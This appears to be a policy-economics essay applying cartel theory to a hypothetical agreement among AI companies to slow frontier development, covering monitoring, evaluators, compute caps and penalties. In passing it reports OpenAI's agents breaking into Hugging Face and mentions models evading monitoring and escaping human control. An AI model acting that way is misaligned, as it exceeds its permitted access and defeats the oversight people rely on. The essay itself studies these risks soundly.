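In the restraint example, *C* is 10, *D* is 16 and *P* is 6. At δ = 0.9 the condition is 3.6*q* ≥ 0.6, so the other companies must have at least a 17 percent chance of detecting a defection each period. At δ = 0.75 the chance must be at least 50 percent. The table also includes the two variants, where a race does the companies little harm (*P* = 9) or ruins them (*P* = 0).

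| Discount factor | Lowest *q* if *P* = 9 | Lowest *q* if *P* = 6 | Lowest *q* if *P* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.75 | Impossible | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | Impossible | 100% | 40% |

Patient companies that fear a race can sustain an agreement even with poor monitoring. If the chance of detecting cheating is 17 percent per period, a company that cheats every period has almost an even chance of going unnoticed for four periods, yet the agreement still deters it. Companies that think a race would do them little harm need much better monitoring, and for impatient ones no monitoring is good enough.

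### Punishing honest firms for bad luck

That condition doesn't account for false alarms. Clarke (1983) points out that firms with imperfect information can never be sure of market conditions, even if they share what they know, so apparent cheating may be chance. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model how a cartel can deal with this. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but not its rivals' output, so a low price could mean either that a rival overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement.

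If the trigger is well chosen, no firm in the model cheats, and every price war follows a spell of weak demand. The firms know this, but they have to start a price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each of them could overproduce and blame weak demand.

Suppose the companies in the restraint example have a discount factor of 0.9 and rely on a signal that raises an alarm in 50 percent of periods when one of them cheats and 5 percent of periods when none does. After an alarm, they race for a while and then return to restraint. The race must last at least six periods to deter cheating. A false alarm comes after 20 periods of restraint on average, so with six-period races the companies spend 6 of every 26 periods racing even though none of them has cheated.

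If false alarms fall to 1 percent, the companies race for five periods after every hundred or so periods of restraint. If they rise to 20 percent, the agreement fails, and even a permanent race would not deter cheating. The companies still catch half of all defections, three times what the simple condition requires, but a company that complies will probably set off a false alarm soon anyway, so it has little to lose by cheating first. The companies need a signal that reacts much more strongly to cheating than to bad luck. They need it more than price-fixers do, since every false alarm would start the race they consider dangerous.

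Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) contrast Stigler's account, in which prices are secret and sales are public, with Green and Porter's, in which the price is public and each firm's output is secret. Frontier AI is closer to Green and Porter's account, because anyone can test a released model but only its developer knows how much effort went into it.

### Railroads and sugar refiners

The best-known test of these ideas is Robert Porter's *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads. The cartel set rates for eastbound freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated openly before the United States had an antitrust law. It gave each railroad a share of the traffic and collected weekly figures on what each had carried, which is close to the method Stigler thought best.

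Porter used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to estimate when the railroads were cooperating and when they were fighting. Prices were about 66 percent higher in cooperative periods, and traffic was about a third lower. The cartel broke down several times and recovered, as Green and Porter's model predicts. Under a grim trigger, it would never have recovered. The pattern is weaker evidence about what caused the price wars, because it would look much the same if some railroads had really cheated and the others had later made peace with them.

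Records of what cartel members said to each other are rarer and more informative. Genesove and Mullin, in *Rules Communication and Collusion* (2001), studied detailed notes on the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners that operated from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. According to their companion chapter, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, the institute's Code of Ethics made the refiners do business in the same way so that a secret discount would stand out, but the institute never fixed prices, production quotas or market shares. Under the code, the refiners gave up the extra profit from charging different customers different prices, as well as some ways of cutting costs.

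At the meetings, refiners decided how the rules applied to new cases, explained moves that others might mistake for cheating, and judged whether suspects had cheated. Some refiners cheated, which does not happen in Green and Porter's model. The others retaliated only mildly, perhaps partly because they had good information. In the restraint example, companies that caught every defection and never raised a false alarm could deter cheating with a race of two periods instead of six. AI companies could hold similar meetings without adopting the price rules. A company with a surprisingly strong new model could then explain it before its rivals sped up.

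### What AI companies can see of each other

| What an agreement might limit | What rivals can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Published rates | Discounts for large customers |
| Public releases | The date and the model's abilities | Stronger models that the company keeps back |
| Training runs | Data centres and some chip orders | When a run starts and how many operations it takes |
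| Algorithmic advances | Better results in later models | The methods behind them |
| Internal use | What the company chooses to publish | How much research its models do |

An agreement about release dates would need little monitoring, but rivals cannot see the activities that firms would have to limit to slow research down. They would have to infer a breach from the next model to appear, which would be late and unreliable evidence. Among smaller models, some developers get as much out of one computing operation as others get out of 61, so an unexpectedly good model might come from a secret training run or from better methods that the agreement allows.

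In early December 2026, Anthropic gave evidence of how noisy the signal is when Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the computing power used to train Claude. If Anthropic and its rivals had agreed to a cap of 10^26 operations per model, and the rivals had used such estimates to enforce it, they could easily have accused Anthropic of cheating when its models were within the limit.

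Counting operations accurately would prevent that mistake, but a company with better algorithms could still pull ahead while obeying the cap. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks relying on a threshold of 10^26 operations alone left the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

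A lower threshold may not last long. An often-cited estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability in pretraining fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, with later training stages included. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 after about 25 months at the older rate, or after seven to ten months at the newer rates. However, the newer rates rest on outside estimates of training compute, and estimates of this kind turned out to be wrong for Claude.

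*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on tracking computing power, since dangerous models might soon need too little of it to attract attention. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described most, but not all, of its 2026 models. The strongest may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and capabilities that turn out to be dangerous may also require that much. Nesov's figures are guesses, and Anthropic has not published the numbers that would settle the matter.

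### Embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator with an employee's access could see most of what rivals can't. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with desks and equipment in the company's offices.

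The first results came on 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evaluators were therefore willing to disagree with their host in public, although nearly four months after the date they were assessing.

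METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows two limits of the method. First, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but a rival has to take those conclusions on trust. Second, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen all of it, so access raises the chance of catching a cheat but doesn't eliminate false alarms.

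Other companies had not gone as far. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had earlier had access, between March and June, to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to some private information about how the companies used them. This is a useful precedent for a restraint agreement, because an evaluator who works with every member can apply the same standard to all of them.

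*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is strong if evaluators are supposed to replace a regulator, but weaker for an agreement between companies, because a member that threw out its evaluators would alert the others. The objection about social ties is harder to answer, since rivals have to believe that an evaluator would report a breach.

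Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are talking about verifying commitments before the science can support it, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for an agreement that limits risk itself, and a reason to prefer a cruder limit that evaluators can check.

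### Measuring the model or counting the chips

Companies could also publish figures about their models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to 2022. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes him admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan published Anthropic's curve within two weeks. Both companies normally keep such information secret, and no agreement obliged them to release it.

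Pretraining loss figures are useful for following one company over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures are less useful for comparing companies, because companies measure loss on different texts. They also don't reflect changes made after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI research they do.

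A company might also manipulate its loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but detecting subtler ones would require reading the training code and data. In some cases it would be unclear whether a change of method counted as cheating.

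Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they were not yet allowed to use. A company that then broke the agreement could quickly catch up to where it would have been without it. *D* therefore keeps growing while the agreement lasts. If *D* in the restraint example grows from 16 to 22, the chance of detection needed at δ = 0.9 rises from 17 to 33 percent, so monitoring would have to improve to keep the agreement equally stable.

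Governments already use computing power to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers must notify the European Commission once a model reaches 10^25. These rules give information to regulators, not to rival firms. They also depend on the size of a single training run, which is a poor guide to what the model can do, given Kaplan's findings.

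The AI Futures Project would have auditors check how a company divides all its computing power. In one version, at least 70 percent has to serve outside customers and 25 percent has to go to safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. A company could not evade this limit by splitting a big training run into small ones, though better algorithms would let it do more with the 5 percent. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the company would have to publish nearly all its work from the safety share. If it used that share to improve its models, its competitors would get the results for free.

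A company could also evade this scheme by selling computing time to an outside firm that generates training data and sends it back, so the proposal forbids members to buy such data or to train on their customers' conversations. The project suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify the shares if penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors as well.

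Technical schemes would rely less on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, also from 2025, proposes a tamper-resistant enclosure with a processor that checks what an AI chip is doing. These methods could confirm that a company kept to a rule without revealing its secrets. But Baker and colleagues noted that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. Their plan also covers projects with thousands of advanced chips, so it would miss more dangerous projects if dangerous models came to need less computing power.

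Several weak methods can together detect enough cheating to sustain an agreement. If auditors, whistleblowers and chip monitors each have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a breach, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will, which is enough to sustain restraint in the example at δ = 0.9. But false alarms also add up. If each method raises a false alarm in 2 percent of periods, the companies would face one in about 6 percent of periods, and if they raced after every alarm, the agreement would fail. They would have to investigate before they retaliated, as the sugar refiners did.

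### When openness raises prices

The refiners' openness with each other also let them overcharge their customers. The institute did not set prices, but prices rose because a refiner that could not hide a discount had less reason to offer one. Prices also rose in Denmark after 1993, when the competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, an increase they could not attribute to costs or demand.

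AI companies that disclosed information to prove they were slowing down could get the same result without intending it. Reports on computing power are the most awkward case. A company that discloses how many chips serve its customers also reveals how much spare capacity it has, and so whether it could take many customers from a rival by cutting its price. Rivals given advance notice of releases would know when they could safely charge more for their existing models.

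Members would avoid most of this, and much of the legal risk of sharing information, if an evaluator saw everything and told them only whether each company kept to the limit. An independent auditor is not a safeguard by itself, since one price-fixing cartel hired an international accounting firm to check its members' sales reports. The evaluators of a restraint agreement would need instructions not to pass on information about prices, costs, customers or spare capacity. But as evaluators pass on less, the other members can check less for themselves, and the agreement depends more on whether they trust the evaluator.

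## The speed of punishment and the end of the race

Even if an evaluator catches a company cheating, the other members need time to respond. They have to check the evidence, agree on what to do and perhaps train a new model of their own, and the cheating company keeps its gain until they finish. How much this delay weakens an agreement depends on interest rates and how soon the race might end, which are both part of the discount factor.

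### What goes into the discount factor

Let *T* be the time in years between a defection and the response, *r* the yearly interest rate, and *h* the hazard, the yearly rate at which the race might end. If the hazard is constant, the race is still going after *T* years with probability exp(−*hT*). A payoff at that point is also worth only exp(−*rT*) as much as the same payoff today. Multiplying the two gives

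δ = exp(−(*r* + *h*)*T*).

A hazard of 1 per year means a chance of 1 − exp(−1), or 63 percent, that the race ends within a year.

If *C*, *D* and *P* are payoffs per year, the critical discount factor δ* is the same as before, and the agreement can hold when

(*r* + *h*)*T* ≤ −ln δ*.

Four equal firms that compete on price have a critical discount factor of 0.75, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. The last column of the table assumes an interest rate of 10 percent.

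| Time until the response | Largest *r* + *h* | Largest chance of the race ending within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 2.5 | 91% |
| 3 months | 1.15 | 65% |
| 6 months | 0.58 | 38% |
| 1 year | 0.29 | 17% |
| 2 years | 0.14 | 4% |

Companies that respond to violations within six weeks can keep an agreement even when they think the race will probably be over within a year, but if they take a year to respond, they need to be fairly confident that the race will continue.

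The earlier formula allowed groups of up to 400 price-setting firms because it left out the hazard. Adding a hazard of 1 to that example lowers the discount factor from 0.9975 to 0.92 and the largest possible group from 400 firms to 12.

### Small, frequent deals and large, rare ones

Firms find it easier to collude when they make many small sales than when they make a few large ones. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Bulk buying raised the value of each contract and lengthened the wait for the next one.

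Suppose two suppliers split contracts that yield a total profit of 10 a month, and each values next month's profit at 0.9 of this month's. A supplier that undercuts the other gains 5 now and loses 5 in every later month, a loss worth 45 today. If the government instead awards one contract a year, with a profit of 120, cheating gains 60 and the later losses are worth only about 24 today, so the agreement no longer holds even though the suppliers sell as much as before.

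According to Ivaldi and colleagues, how often firms can change their prices matters most, because it determines how soon they can retaliate. A large training run resembles a yearly contract. If nobody reviews a company's compliance until a six-month run is over, a single decision to cheat brings six months of gains. Monthly allowances of computing power, with a check at the end of each month, would make each possible breach smaller and the response quicker. The results would also have to come out promptly, since even detailed information does little for an agreement if it arrives late.

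### Leads that outlast the punishment

A shop that cuts its price attracts extra customers only until its rivals match the cut, but a company that secretly trains a better model keeps that model after its rivals return to racing. The company may therefore earn more while being punished than an ordinary participant in the race, which would make its *P* higher.

The incentive constraint, *C* ≥ (1 − δ)*D* + δ*P*, requires *C* to be at least as large as a weighted average of *D* and *P*. *D* is larger than *C* by definition. If *P* is at least as large as *C*, the average exceeds *C* at every discount factor below 1, and the agreement cannot be sustained however patient the firms are. In the restraint example, a lead that raises *P* from 6 to 8 raises the threshold discount factor from 0.6 to 0.75. A lead that raises *P* to 10, the value of *C*, makes the agreement impossible to sustain.

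Leads can fade as rivals copy methods and hire away staff. Suppose a lead is worth 8 a year when the punishment begins and loses half its value each year, and *r* + *h* is 0.3. If a lead of initial value *V* decays at rate λ, it is worth as much as a constant payment of

*V*(*r* + *h*)/(*r* + *h* + λ).

Here λ is 0.69, so the payment is about 2.4 a year. *P* rises to 8.4 and the threshold to 0.79. The agreement can survive if the others respond within about nine months, compared with twenty months without a lead. A permanent lead of the same size would raise *P* to 14 and rule out the agreement.

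### What a hidden head start is worth

One way to measure a lead is to compare models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A company that keeps up this pace for *m* months multiplies its horizon by 2^(*m*/3.6). The table shows how far ahead of its rivals the company would finish if they all started level.

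| Length of the hidden head start | Lead if rivals paused | Lead if rivals advanced at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.2 times |

Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November. If two companies started there and one paused for six months while the other secretly carried on, the cheat would reach about 86 hours. Its rival could then resume at full speed and still be six months behind, because catching up requires moving faster than the leader. The table also shows that members lose less to a cheat under pacing than under a pause, because they keep moving.

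These ratios depend on the accuracy of the trend behind them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task and found that this changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent. The horizons could still be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect both companies' models, so it would change the 27-hour and 86-hour figures more than the ratio between them.

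Equal proportional increases in an AI model's time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the relation between task length and difficulty was close to regular above 30 minutes, so this is less of a problem for models already far beyond that point.

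A more serious objection is that benchmarks may overstate the value of a lead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. The length in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If Naam is right, a six-month head start on messy research work is worth less than the table suggests.

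Cheating could be worth more if the company used its hidden model to speed up its own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If a secret model doubled the company's pace again, six months of cheating would give it a tenfold lead over rivals that had paused, and the lead would keep growing after they responded.

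### A race with a last round

Firms in a repeated game have a reason to keep an agreement only while they expect the game to continue. Suppose two companies know that their race will end after four rounds. In the fourth round, neither can be punished later, so both defect. Since they will defect in the fourth round whatever happens, cooperating in the third brings no later benefit, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to the second round and then the first. Economists call this backward induction, and it fails when there is no known last round.

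*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested the argument on 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played prisoner's dilemma games against a new partner each time. In some sessions, the roll of a four-sided die gave each game a three-in-four chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted four rounds on average. In others, the students knew that each game would last exactly four rounds. The table shows the percentage who cooperated from the fourth game on, when they had some practice.

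| Round | Random ending | Fixed ending after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 35 |
| 2 | 41 | 22 |
| 3 | 39 | 19 |
| 4 | 35 | 11 |

In the known last round, people cooperated about as rarely as in games of a single round. They also cooperated less from the start than in games with an uncertain ending and the same expected length. A third of the students still began by cooperating, although backward induction predicts no cooperation at all when the ending is fixed. They moved closer to that prediction with practice, as cooperation across all rounds of the fixed games fell from 32 percent in the first game to between 15 and 21 percent from the seventh game on.

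An AI race could end in a decisive win for one company, in a catastrophe, or in AI that improves itself so quickly that no rival can respond. Axios quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, comparing such an "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Nobody knows when the race will end, so it is more like the game with the die. In the model by Stafford and Trager, every new discovery by the leader has the same chance of being the last, so the players never learn that the end is near.

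Real companies may see the end coming. Suppose they expect that by next January the hazard will be too high for the agreement to hold. They then expect to race in January, so they have no reason to hold back in December, and the agreement unravels as if January were a fixed last round. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as implying that, on a simple extrapolation, full self-improvement is less than a year away. If the hazard is 1 and interest is 10 percent, companies with a threshold of 0.75 would have to respond to cheating within about three months. Reports on how close the companies are to automating research are valuable for safety, but they could weaken an agreement by making the end easier to predict.

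The hazard works like a higher interest rate, as assumed so far, only if a company's payoff when the race ends doesn't depend on whether it cheated. In the standard model of collusion with innovation, which Ivaldi and colleagues set out for two firms, a breakthrough drives one of them out with probability ρ each period. The critical discount factor is 1/[2(1 − ρ)], so it rises from 0.5 when ρ is zero to 0.625 when ρ is 20 percent, and collusion is impossible when ρ is above one half. The two firms in this model are equally likely to make the breakthrough even if one has cut its price, whereas cheating on a restraint agreement changes each company's chance of making it.

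Suppose the companies in the restraint example also face a 0.2 hazard that one of them wins decisively, and that the win is worth 200. Each company normally has a 50 percent chance of being the winner, but a defector has a 60 percent chance until its rival responds. The extra 10 percentage points add 0.2 × 200 × 0.1 = 4 to *D*, which raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.71. If the defector's lead persists, so that it still has a 55 percent chance after the response, the threshold is 0.83.

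The risk of catastrophe strengthens restraint when racing increases that risk. With interest at 10 percent and a hazard of 0.1, holding back permanently is worth 10/0.2 = 50, while racing at the same hazard is worth 6/0.2 = 30. If racing raises the hazard to 0.5 and a catastrophe leaves the companies with nothing, racing is worth only 6/0.6 = 10, so the loss from a collapse of the agreement doubles from 20 to 40. An approaching end to the race therefore strengthens restraint if the companies mainly fear disaster, but weakens it if they mainly expect to win.

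### Growth and temptation

Steady growth makes collusion easier, because the profits a firm would lose in a price war are larger than those it can gain today. Ivaldi and colleagues show that firms in a market growing at rate *g* per period behave as if their discount factor were (1 + *g*)δ rather than δ. For two price-setting firms in a market growing 50 percent a year, the critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The result assumes that growth does not attract new firms, which is doubtful in AI.

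A temporary boom makes collusion harder. If two firms normally split a yearly profit of 100 and this year's profit is 200, a firm that cheats gains an extra 100 instead of the usual 50, and still loses 50 a year afterward. The threshold rises to 0.67.

Rotemberg and Saloner based the theory in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) on this imbalance. The firms in their model see how strong demand is before they set their prices. When it is strong enough to make cheating worthwhile, they agree on a lower price, which prevents cheating rather than punishing it, because firms gain less by undercutting a lower price. Green and Porter's theory predicts price wars after weak demand, but according to the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), the railroad cartel that Porter studied had its price wars when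 demand was high. Rotemberg and Saloner found the same for American carmakers in the 1950s, and that cement prices tended to fall when the economy was strong.

Later evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* examines prices and margins in manufacturing and finds little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as Rotemberg and Saloner would expect. When booms follow a predictable cycle, the theory predicts that firms are most tempted to cheat at the start of a downturn, when demand is still high but they expect it to fall.

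AI companies would face both effects. If they expect revenue to keep growing for years, they have more to lose by cheating. If they think this year's customers will stay with whichever supplier they choose now, or that one coming breakthrough will decide the race, the immediate gain from cheating is unusually large. A price cartel can get through such a period by easing its terms. If the breakthrough were dangerous, a safety agreement would instead have to tighten its limits when members were most tempted to break them.

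### When punishment endangers the punisher

A threat to resume racing does not deter cheating if the other firms would not carry it out. In the earlier game of chicken, a lone racer creates a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each firm's payoff by a further 250. A firm that races while its rival holds back then expects 47, more than the 44 it gets if both hold back. The rival expects −7 if it keeps holding back and −10 if it races too, so its best response is to let the cheat win.

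Even when racing is the best response to a rival that races, the companies still face the problem of renegotiation, which *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) addresses. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if its members never all prefer to switch from one part of the plan to another. An agreement that punishes violations with permanent racing is not renegotiation-proof, because once the race began, the companies would all prefer to go back to the slowdown.

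A penalty can pass it if the injured company gains from carrying it out. Suppose that after a defection in the restraint example, the defector must hold back for one period while its rival moves ahead. The defector gets 0, the rival gets 16, and both then return to 10. At a discount factor of 0.8:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 50, while defecting and then accepting the penalty is worth 48.
- Once caught, accepting the penalty is worth 40, while racing for another period and accepting it afterwards is worth 38.
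- The injured company gets 56 by insisting on the penalty and 50 by forgiving the defector.

No company has a reason to depart from the plan if the discount factor is at least 0.6, the same threshold as for permanent racing. However, one company still speeds up for a period, which may be dangerous. The defector could instead compensate its rival with money, chips or licensed technology.

The companies could also make their threat automatic, for example by letting an outside arbiter lift everyone's limits after a confirmed breach. That would stop them from backing down, but a mistaken finding would then start a race that no member wanted.

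### Penalties that do not restart the race

| Penalty | How quickly it could work | Cost to other members | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips or cloud services | Days or weeks | Lost sales for the supplier | Little effect on a company with its own supply |
| Taking a deposit | Once an arbiter has ruled | None | Too small to offset a decisive win |
| Public exposure | At once | Little | Depends on how staff and customers react |
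| Ending technology sharing | At once | The defector stops sharing too | Little effect on a leader |
| State penalties | Often months or years | Little | Limited to companies within the state's reach |

Withholding computing power directly limits how much a company can exploit a persistent lead, because it needs chips to use a model as well as to train it. This would hurt companies that rent their computing power, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, more than Google. A supplier that competes with its customer might also be too eager to find a breach.

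Deposits can deter cheating even in a last round, if whoever holds the money outlasts the race. The holder should be a third party, since rivals that stood to receive the money would have a reason to make false accusations. Suppose a member loses its deposit in 50 percent of the periods when it cheats and, by mistake, in 5 percent of those when it complies. Cheating gains 6, as in the restraint example, and the discount factor is 0.9. The deposit must be at least 6/(0.9 × 0.45), or about 15. Mistakes would cost an honest member about 0.7 per period, much less than the 4 it gains from restraint. But if cheating also raised the chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 by 10 percentage points, the deposit would have to be more than 250.

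Publicly exposing a violation takes little effort and may affect the company's staff most. Some employees who signed the petition for a slowdown might leave a company that secretly broke an agreement, though others might stay because it had taken the lead.

In the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the state that is ahead can punish cheating by no longer sharing its discoveries. If companies used the same penalty, it would work mainly against those that are behind, since a leader has less to learn from the others. Members should keep sharing safety research even with a company that cheats, because withholding it would make that company's models more dangerous to everyone.

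A government, unlike the companies, can forbid a defector to use a model it trained in breach of the agreement. If the ban lasted until the others had caught up, the lead would be worth little and *P* would fall back below *C*. A fine imposed after two years of litigation would not have this effect, so the government would need the power to stop the model's use, including inside the company, while it investigated. It would have no such power over a developer in another country.

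## Newcomers, open-weight models and firms outside the agreement

A restraint agreement binds only the companies that sign it, so members cannot accuse an outsider of cheating. Every month that members hold back gives outsiders a chance to catch up or take the members' customers. Some outsiders have not yet built a strong model. Others are only a few months behind the leaders, and several of these publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

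### How entry undoes a cartel

The six firms in the first example shared a monopoly profit of 60 million a month. Suppose anyone can enter their industry by paying fixed costs of 2 million a month, and each newcomer charges the cartel price and gets an equal share. A seventh firm would earn about 8.6 million, so it enters. Others follow until there are 30 firms, each earning just enough to cover its fixed costs. Customers still pay the cartel price, but the members' extra profit is gone. With price competition, sustaining the agreement also requires a discount factor of at least 0.97 with 30 firms, compared with 0.83 with six.

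Outsiders already in the market can do damage sooner. In the earlier model of quantity competition, suppose five of seven equal firms agree to cut output and the other two respond by producing more. The price doubles, but each member earns 20 percent less than under full competition, while each outsider earns four times as much as before. If six of the seven join, each member earns about 19 percent more than under full competition. Artificial Analysis's September ranking had a similar split, with five American developers and two Chinese ones.

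An outsider selling a harmless model takes revenue from members of a restraint agreement, but it does not take away the lower risk of disaster that they want. In the restraint example, if outsiders win customers worth 2 per period from each member that holds back, *C* falls from 10 to 8 and the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If they win customers worth 4, holding back is worth no more than racing. Outsiders are already strong enough to compete for such customers. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot charged half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for a model that scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 58 for Opus.

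### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the members are *G* months ahead of the nearest outsider, and both have been advancing at the same speed. If the members slow to a fraction *s* of that speed and the outsider does not slow, the lead shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month. The outsider draws level after

*G*/(1 − *s*) months.

| Members' speed | Months until a six-month lead is gone | Months until a three-month lead is gone |
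|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 24 | 12 |
| Half | 12 | 6 |
| A quarter | 8 | 4 |
| Full stop | 6 | 3 |

If the members have a six-month lead, the total delay is six months at any of these speeds. They make six months of progress in twelve months at half speed and none in six months at a standstill, so either way they end up six months behind where they would have been.

Amodei sets the same limit in a September essay, writing that pacing within democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

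The members' speed still matters because it determines when the delay comes. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after six more months of progress at full speed. An outsider six months behind would reach that point in month 12. Members at half speed would reach it in the same month, having used their whole lead. At three-quarter speed they would reach it in month 8, only two months later than at full speed. Four months of their lead would then be unused.

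Members may also want to keep part of their lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead, or a quarter, on safety. The same share of a three-to-six-month lead would be about three to six weeks.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. Amodei has proposed a milder measure, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about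 three and a half to five months. If China did not slow down too, a three-month lead would cover the first delay but not the second.

If the members can predict when their lead will run out, the agreement also has a known last round and could unravel early.

### How far behind the outsiders are

The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. It finds that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An agreement among today's leading American firms could therefore have outsiders in the United States, such as Amazon, as well as abroad.

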